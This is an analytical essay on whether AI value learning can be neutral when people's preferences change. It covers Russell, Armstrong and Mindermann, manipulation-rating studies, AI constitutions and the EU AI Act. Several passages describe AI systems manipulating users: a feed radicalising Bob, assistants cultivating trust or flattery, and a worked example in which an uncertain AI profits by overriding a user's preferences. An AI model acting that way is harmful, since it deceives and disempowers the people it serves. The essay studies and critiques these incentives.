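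One objection to Ammann's work on value change is that people's terminal values, the things they value for their own sake, stay fixed, and only the instrumental values that serve them change. For example, someone who likes chocolate wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolate, and loses interest when he learns that it is empty. A terminal value could even be a view about how one's other values ought to change. If the objection is right, an AI that found a person's terminal values could safely let everything else vary.

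Nora Ammann replies in *1. Premise one* (2023) that this theory can accommodate any change. If a man called Garry comes to love poetry, one can say that he always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. One could say the same if he had come to love jazz, so the theory gives no reason to expect either. She also describes a child who hates violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If later experience determines which view the child adopts, the adult's values were not already present in the child.

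This reply suggests that an AI would struggle to identify people's fixed values, though it doesn't prove that nobody has them. Garry's life might fit a terminal value of pleasure, beauty or his friends' approval, and an assistant would treat him differently depending on which it served. Defenders of fixed values can also hardly deny that real people confuse means with ends. The values they want an AI to serve are therefore a kind of idealised preference, and designers would again have to choose how to idealise.

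### What two weeks of choices revealed

*Moral Change or Noise?* tested how much records of people's choices can reveal about why their answers change. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so the researchers could check whether people answered the same question the same way. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

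On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They split participants at the median on both measures.

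| | Steadier model across sessions | Less steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Dividing at the median puts about half of any group on the unsteady side, so these figures don't show that half of people have unstable morals. A model trained on each person's own choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, models trained on a single session also got significantly worse over later questions in three of four tests.

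The people with steadier answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they had grown tired and stopped reading everything, an AI should probably give more weight to their early answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow their later ones. Their choices fit both explanations. The researchers regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

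That recommendation supports the technical view up to a point. An interview might reveal that one participant stopped considering patients' drinking because she had decided that illness shouldn't be a punishment, while another did so to finish quickly. Few people would object if a designer ignored the second change. But the participants were members of the public judging invented patients over a fortnight, and nobody was trying to change their minds. Reasons are a less reliable guide when an AI may have supplied them. Influenced Bob could give plenty of reasons for his new beliefs, but he would have learned them from his feed.

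### Knowing everything about Bob and Diana

Suppose a designer knows every psychological fact about Bob and Diana, including what they remember and regret, how they would react to any experience, and what they think of being influenced.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a designer who lacks complete psychological knowledge, because their model leaves out people's reasons. They find that the difficulty remains even when the designer fully knows people's "(stated) preferences", but this doesn't refute someone who wants richer models. A fairer test would assume complete psychological knowledge.

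| Question | Would complete knowledge of their psychology answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will Diana be glad of the nudge afterwards? | Yes |
| Did she install the trainer so that it would push her? | Yes |
| Would influenced Bob still want the content if he knew why the feed showed it to him? | Yes |
| Are the conspiracy theories false? | No, but other facts would |
| Can gladness afterwards justify overriding reluctance beforehand? | No |
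| Should natural Bob's objection still bind the AI after he has changed his mind? | No |

In some cases the answers in the first three rows would be enough. Diana might complain about her trainer but still want it to carry on. Influenced Bob might be furious to learn that the feed had targeted him because he was lonely. Hardly anyone would then oppose the nudge or defend the feed, so the technical view would be right for practical purposes. Nobody knows how many real cases are like this.

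In other cases the disagreement continues at every higher level of preference. Energised Diana may think that her tired self deserves no say, while tired Diana thinks that her energised self is a bully. The designer can find out what each self thinks about who should decide, but they disagree about that too, so their answers give her no reason to prefer one self to the other.

On the ethical view, facts about a person cannot settle which self to serve. The argument goes back to David Hume, who observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to value learning. A designer might try to avoid the problem by assuming that a person has a utility function and using data only to estimate it, but Spizzirri calls that assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

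Hume's observation applies just as much to easy cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. The facts about a drowning child don't entail that you should pull him out. You also need the premise that his life matters, but everyone accepts it. Diana's case is harder because people dispute the premise it needs, for example that later gratitude can make up for earlier reluctance. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that some values have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for an AI to learn. The ethical view requires only the weaker claim that two people could agree on every fact about Diana's mind and still disagree about the nudge.

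No psychologist could discover that "good for Diana" means what she would want after clear and informed reflection. A defender of the technical view might reply with this definition, since the designer knows how Diana would respond to any course of reflection and so would already know what is good for her. But someone who thinks exercise is good for Diana whatever she would want could accept all the same psychological data and reject the definition.

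### Learning what people call manipulation

If the missing premise is ethical, perhaps an AI could learn it from people too. Designers could ask raters which conversations are manipulative and train the AI to avoid what they condemn. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers human feedback as a way to handle disagreement over what manipulation is, but warns that users have a "questionable track-record" of spotting it.

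For *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), annotators compared a "base" answer from an AI with a "provoked" one, and picked the provoked answer as more manipulative in 72% of ratings. Pairs of annotators agreed 59% of the time. That sounds like modest agreement, but annotators who chose the provoked answer 72% of the time at random would agree just as often:

0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

The raters shared a general tendency but showed little sign of agreeing about particular answers. Still, their majority votes matched an AI judge on 84.3% of the questions without a tie, compared with 77.4% expected by chance, so the ratings were not pure noise.

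*CogManip* (2026) compared human and AI scores for 1,680 dialogues. The AI judge mostly gave scores between 20 and 40, while some people's scores ranged from 0 to 120. The researchers therefore rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread. After that, human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.459, which the researchers present as strong evidence of consistency. This correlation is far higher than chance would produce, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

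The rescaling also removes a disagreement that an AI would have to resolve. Suppose one annotator scores three conversations 0, 10 and 20 for manipulation, and another scores them 100, 110 and 120. Their rescaled scores are identical, although the first annotator sees hardly any manipulation and the second sees a lot in all three. An assistant trained on the rescaled scores could learn which conversation is worst, but not whether any of them is acceptable.

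Another approach measures the AI's behaviour separately from its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the AI's messages and measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a control condition. Separate measures are useful because an AI can try a guilt trip that fails, or change someone's mind fairly. But someone must decide what counts as a manipulative cue before researchers can count any.

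More raters and clearer instructions would reduce the noise, but designers would still have to choose whose judgements to use and when to collect them. Natural Bob might call his feed manipulative, whereas influenced Bob might call it honest and accuse newspapers of manipulation. If assistants flattered everyone for ten years, raters might come to see flattery as ordinary politeness, and the assistants would have helped set the standard used to judge them. Spizzirri describes a similar problem with consent. Users may approve an assistant's actions because they trust it, but its training may have cultivated that trust because trusting users are easier to assist.

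A company could avoid this by using only judgements made before the assistants arrived, but that would preserve the mistakes of that time. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and an AI that permanently followed their standards would have kept doing so.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some ethical claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a correct answer about which Diana the trainer should serve. The designer would then have reason to look for evidence, to remain uncertain in the meantime, and perhaps to ask a capable AI for help.

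This would not turn the question into one about Diana's psychology. Some realists think ethical facts are facts about the natural world, such as what makes human lives flourish, and on their view research on health and friendship would be relevant. But a company that relied on such research would be acting on a view about which lives are good, as Nussbaum does openly. Many of the company's users might reject that view even if it were true.

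Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the debate about moral realism has limited significance for designers, because in practice they can only align an AI with somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not any facts make those beliefs true. Gabriel adds that even someone who had found the moral truth probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live. Building that truth into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who disagreed.

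A moral realist could reply that governments abolished slavery without waiting for slave owners to agree. The objection to imposing values is also a moral claim, so if there are moral truths, it must be one of them to be correct. Gabriel's argument is more persuasive while nobody can show which moral theory is true, and Gabriel doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth.

### A fair way of choosing

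On the political view, designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Gabriel discusses three ways to find them.

One approach is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights, which different traditions endorse for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out only some actions, and a video feed doesn't violate them by changing Bob's opinions. Rights to goods such as education would give designers more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. However, the documents differed substantially over what the principles meant, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

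Another is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to leave room for human control. Someone who didn't know whether he would be Bob or the owner of Bob's feed might well forbid hidden persuasion, since he could lose more from it than he would gain. It is less clear whether he would count becoming a contented conspiracy theorist as a loss, because he has set aside the moral beliefs he would need to decide.

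The last option is to combine people's views by voting or some other method of social choice. Gabriel notes that impossibility theorems limit every such method. An AI that influences preferences adds another difficulty, because a popular assistant could help create the majority that approves of it. Someone would have to decide when to hold the vote and how to protect voters from the system they were voting on.

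A fair procedure is also limited to rules that engineers know how to build. Gabriel questions the idea that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load in any values later. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which suits utilitarianism better than it suits rights that must be respected however much would be gained by breaking them. If voters decided that an AI must never change anyone's mind by stealth, engineers might struggle to guarantee that in a system they had trained to maximise reward.

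LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". On this account, alignment is a continuing task for institutions, in which the people a system affects can contest how it works. Bob's case then involves other people too, because an AI that pleased all his possible selves could still make his sister miserable.

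This approach lets designers act while people still disagree. A legislature that represented both fitness enthusiasts and people who prefer not to exercise could require every trainer to have an off switch, without deciding which Diana is right. The approach still has moral premises. Gabriel starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and someone who thinks the faithful should rule over unbelievers would reject that. The approach also works better for general rules than for individual decisions. Even with the off switch, a designer has to decide whether nudges are on when Diana first opens the app.

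### How friends manage without a theory

Carroll and colleagues find some hope in the fact that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They think AI assistants might do the same. They also note that societies live with impossibility results about combining different people's preferences.

The observation does show that acceptable help doesn't depend on having a theory. Someone can take a drunk friend's car keys without having studied moral philosophy. An assistant that aimed only to be acceptable could choose from many courses of action without knowing which was best.

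The choice between a person's selves may still be hard. One friend who finds Diana on the couch drags her out for a run, and another sits down beside her and opens a packet of crisps. Both may be good friends, but each has sided with one of her selves, probably without noticing. When people discuss such choices, for instance whether to keep encouraging a friend like Derek to write poetry, they often disagree.

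Friends can usually leave the choice unspoken because they know each other well, they can argue, and a mistake affects few people. A company that trained an assistant to imitate good friends would have to decide which friends to imitate, and the assistant would then take the same side with millions of people.

Psychiatry has had to make the choice explicit, because clinicians can treat people by force. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* explains that some patients want to instruct clinicians in advance to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. These directives are also called "Ulysses contracts", after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. The main concern is how to be sure that the patient's decision-making capacity is impaired when clinicians overrule her.

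Clinicians would have a reason to follow the earlier self if they found the later self impaired, but they can't always make that finding. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that supporters usually intend such contracts to bind a later self who is most likely still legally competent. Clinicians then have two clear instructions from the same competent person, one in the directive and one from the patient in front of them.

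Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). German law had no explicit provision for them when *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022) appeared, although it recognised other advance directives as binding. Two patients with the same illness, written wishes and later refusal could therefore have been in different legal positions in Amsterdam and Berlin, and examining their minds would not have revealed the difference.

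## What this means for value learning as a neutral method

Dutch and German lawmakers had to decide which of a patient's instructions doctors should follow. Value learning seems to spare AI designers that kind of decision, because the system learns from each user what that user wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known case for this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes three principles:

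1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean much more than tastes. They include which of two possible lives you would choose if you could watch a film showing each in full detail. A machine that is uncertain about your preferences has a reason to ask before acting. It also has a reason to let you switch it off, because you would probably do so only if it was about to do something you didn't want.

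### What Russell claims

Critics have asked Russell whose values he would put into the machines. He replies that he doesn't want to install any value system of his own. Machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and they could keep a separate model for everyone on Earth. Russell uses the word "preferences" instead of "values" because it seems to "steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality".

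Russell objects to writing values into machines partly for safety reasons. He thinks designers who tried would probably get the values wrong, perhaps catastrophically. He could be right about that even though his own method has some ethical premises. He assumes that machines should serve people's preferences, provisionally counts everyone equally, and suggests that machines may have to make an exception for people who want others to suffer.

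Russell also distinguishes finding out what one already prefers from coming to prefer something else. A woman who tries olives for the first time and dislikes them has learned about her own preferences, whereas a drug that made her crave olives would change them. Russell warns that a machine could gain by making people easier to satisfy. He doesn't think designers can prevent this by forbidding machines to change preferences at all, because any useful household robot is likely to affect its owner's preferences.

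Russell tentatively proposes that machines learn which ways of changing their preferences people find acceptable. Many people think that travelling or spending time alone to think might improve their preferences. Russell calls such a process "preference-neutral" if the person doesn't expect it to move her preferences in any particular direction. He contrasts this with nudges towards longer and healthier lives, which assume a particular idea of a better life.

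Whether a process is neutral in this sense depends on how well anyone can predict its effects. A student may have no idea how a year abroad will change her, but an AI that has followed thousands of similar students might predict that she will come home less religious. If it then recommended either going or staying, it would be favouring a direction. As AI gets better at predicting people, fewer processes will count as neutral. Russell accepts that some people may strongly disagree about which processes are neutral. He later co-wrote the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which examines changing preferences in more detail.

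### Justification, effect and equal treatment

A method can be neutral in one way and not in another. For example, a public library that lends any book to anyone has neutrality of justification, because its founders can justify it without deciding which books are good. It may still draw young people away from their village's religion, and it would then lack neutrality of effect. It also needs a rule for who gets a popular book first, and it has neutrality between people only if that rule favours nobody.

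Russell doesn't claim neutrality of effect. An assistant could lack it even if it faithfully served the preferences it had learned, as a simple model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* shows. Without random changes and the influence of friends, the model is:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t)) + w · (E(t) − V(t))

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

Here V is the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. The assistant pulls the user towards its estimate with strength α, the user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If circumstances change steadily by v per step, the user eventually trails behind them by

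(v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

With v = 1 and w = 0.5, the user trails by 2 without an assistant. With an assistant, and with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the user trails by 6. The assistant triples the gap just by reflecting the user's recent values back. The model assumes that users drift towards the assistant's picture of them, and only experiments could show how strong this effect is.

When an AI's actions affect several people, neutrality between them becomes an issue. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* prints Russell's reply to an essay arguing that no single set of values suits everyone. Russell agrees, but says that an AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect the values of whichever group its actions affected. He says that where people's preferences conflict, someone has to make trade-offs, whether an AI, the United Nations or God. He adds that your right to life outweighs another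 person's religious belief that requires killing you. Most people would agree, but Russell is relying on a moral rule here as well as on adding up utilities, since the total could favour the killing if enough believers cared enough.

The claim that designers install no ideal of their own requires neutrality of justification, which means that their reasons for the design must not depend on a contested view of what is good or right. Uneven effects would not refute the claim. An assistant with a single user could avoid many of the trade-offs between people, but its designers would still need neutral reasons for interpreting the user's behaviour as they do and for serving some of the user's preferences over others.

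### One choice with opposite explanations

Interpreting behaviour is difficult even if people's preferences never change. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

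Suppose a man can order a salad or a burger and always orders the salad.

| His scores for salad and burger | How he chooses | What he orders | What an AI should order for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | He picks the higher score | Salad | Salad |
| −1 and 1 | He picks the lower score | Salad | Burger |
| 0 and 0 | He picks salad whatever the scores | Salad | Either |

All three explanations fit every meal he will ever order, so watching him for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

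The AI has no safe option either. If it orders salad and the second explanation is true, the man gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average under either of the first two explanations, and no other way of choosing has a smaller worst-case loss. The example illustrates a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work. Whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

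When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They define the opposite of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. The opposite planner and the opposite reward function then produce the original behaviour:

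(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A program needs only a few extra symbols to turn an explanation into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple.

Simplicity even favours explanations that nobody believes. One of the simplest gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. Writing it down takes little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation must also record the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes believable explanations longer, but they don't prove it, partly because nobody has a precise definition of "believable". Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that makes the believable explanation short.

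A defender of value learning could object that nobody really thinks the man hates salad. Designers can rule out the second explanation by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want, which people of almost any moral outlook could accept. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that humans must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include beliefs about what counts as rational. The result therefore refutes the idea that an AI could learn preferences from behaviour alone, but it leaves open whether uncontroversial assumptions would be enough.

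In many ordinary cases, what a person says and does can be explained in more than one way. Russell imagines a woman called Harriet who says she would like to want cake less. He thinks she already prefers a future with less cake, so eating it is a mistake, and she needs help to act on her preference. But she may love cake wholeheartedly and only be saying what her friends expect. An assistant that hid the cake would be assuming Russell's explanation is right, and which explanation people favour often reflects how much they value self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

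Evidence about how people decide might help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may have called to make money, because her cards will probably win, or to flatter her opponent by losing, because his confidence suggests that he will win. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she was thinking about the cards or about her opponent, but we would need to know what the signals in her brain meant.

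### What influence adds

Influence makes behaviour still harder to interpret. Suppose a feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he now clicks on every conspiracy video. He may have new preferences and be pursuing them rationally, or he may have the same preferences as before and the feed has overridden his ability to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation can fit everything a person does before and after the influence. The AI therefore needs a further assumption to tell whether it has served Bob or manipulated him.

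Russell's main safeguard, uncertainty about what people want, doesn't always remove the incentive to change them. For example, suppose an AI is 95% sure that Bob's original preferences are his true ones. If it leaves him alone, he gets 0.10 per step whichever preferences are his true ones. If it overrides him, he gets only 0.06 by his original preferences but 1 by the new ones, which are easy to satisfy. The AI expects overriding him to be worth

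0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.107

This is slightly more than 0.10, so the AI overrides Bob on the small chance that the new preferences are his true ones. The numbers are illustrative, but Armstrong and Mindermann give the general formula. A designer could remove the incentive by assigning zero probability to the new preferences being Bob's true ones, but this would amount to deciding in advance that they don't count.

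Derek's case showed that even an AI that knew every reward function correctly would need to be told which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues call specifying this "a normative choice". In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot that keeps to a user's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned.

### A good assistant as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2024 paper, propose that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common measure. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a surgeon or a violinist. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year for surgeons should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A single reward function must rate one career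 higher or rate them equally, and neither describes her. Russell's two-film test has the same limitation because it allows only preference or indifference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with normative standards that suit its social role, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor or a teacher. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in such systems should help negotiate what that means. Those people might agree, for example, that an assistant should remind Alice of her diet once and then order her burger.

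People can accept a standard that goes against what they want in a particular case, as a footballer does when she accepts a penalty against her team. This is a response to the objection, which a defender of preferences could make, that negotiators will simply be pursuing their own preferences. A harder objection is that people also disagree about roles, such as whether a good assistant does as it is told or gives its own opinion. Negotiation would give more people a say in the ethical choice, in the spirit of Gabriel's political view, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that it would produce a neutral method.

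### Imposing less

Defenders of value learning can concede that it isn't perfectly neutral but argue that it imposes less than building in an ethical view. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users ask for burgers, and five of those 60 are conflicted, like Alice. If the company builds in the view that burgers are bad, the assistant will overrule 55 people who have no doubts. An assistant that learns from each user has to take sides only in the other five cases, and users can correct it when it misreads them. This defence rests mainly on the premise that people should generally run their own lives, which is accepted by people with very different religions and politics, though not by everyone.

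This is a good reason to prefer learning for many tasks. When an assistant books flights, the designers' assumptions about rationality and changing selves will rarely make a difference. It is a weaker reason for a feed or AI companion that people use every day for years, because the system helps to form the preferences it later defers to. Counting how many people an AI overrules can even favour manipulation, because a company that persuaded all 100 users to want burgers without reservation would overrule nobody.

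Written values also have the advantage that people can read them and object. If an engineer assumes that Harriet's cake is a mistake, that assumption may exist only as a setting in a model of human error. A system that learns values may therefore impose less on its users but make what it does impose harder for them to notice.

### Rules from companies and legislators

Leading AI companies don't rely on learning from users alone. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training its Claude models, partly to rank their responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules. It takes good values to mean genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

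The rules on influence in Anthropic's constitution for Claude are mostly procedural. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It should also avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection, which requires some way of judging what an idealised version of the user would endorse. Other rules are substantive, because Anthropic regards fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a sign of care. A chatbot that followed the constitution would therefore have to treat a widower's preference for it over his friends as a concern. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, objects that it is unclear which sources Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on and how the company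 ranks those sources.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. Users and developers can override most guidelines. The chain of command is a formal choice because it combines conflicting instructions by rank. When a user's instructions conflict with each other, the later one normally prevails, so Alice would get her fast food even though she had earlier asked the assistant to refuse. The Model Spec also makes a procedural choice by forbidding the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, for instance by manipulating them psychologically or hiding relevant facts.

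Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines procedural and substantive tests. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
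- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The conditions on techniques and informed decisions are procedural. Applying the condition on informed decisions means comparing what people did with what they would otherwise have done, so a court would have to choose a baseline. The condition on harm is substantive, because somebody has to decide which outcomes are bad for people and how bad they are. A deceptive feed that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist who harmed nobody might fall outside the ban. The article is also hard to apply to a gradual change in what someone wants, because it concerns decisions.

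The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. The AI Act's preamble says that a company can break the ban on manipulation without intending harm, and that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment. It also says that common and legitimate advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Legislators who accept advertising as normal have judged which influences people should expect to live with.

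### Measuring distorted values

Researchers who want to know whether AI distorts people's values must first decide what counts as distortion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", and separately counted cases where the distortion appeared to have happened.

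| What might be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The percentages for actual distortion correspond to about 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

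One Claude model screened the conversations and another graded those that remained as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. That test is lenient, because two graders picking from four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product with its own models.

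Finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that there were none. Sharma and colleagues had to rely on signs within a single conversation, such as expressions of regret. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and said, "it wasn't me". But influenced Bob doesn't regret his new values, so this method would miss the most successful kind of influence. The researchers say their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

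Their standard is authenticity to a person's own values, by which they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. They illustrate it with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. If a conversation with an AI pressures this person, without their realising it, into putting economic needs above the environment, the judgement is inauthentic. The same is true if the pressure goes the other way, so the standard doesn't favour either decision about the forest.

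It does take a side on how people should arrive at their values. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are something "each person must discover for themselves". Someone who believes that moral truth comes from a religious authority might reject that. If he regularly asked Claude what his faith required and did as it said, the researchers could classify him as handing over his moral judgement, while he might consider himself properly obedient. They grant that deference isn't always harmful, and is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. To apply that test to him, they would still have to decide which of his values were his own.

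The study also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness in training AI on short-term preferences, or that people may have a lasting desire to defer. A company that trains its models on those ratings risks encouraging more such conversations, but if it trains against them to protect authenticity, it overrules what its users say they like.
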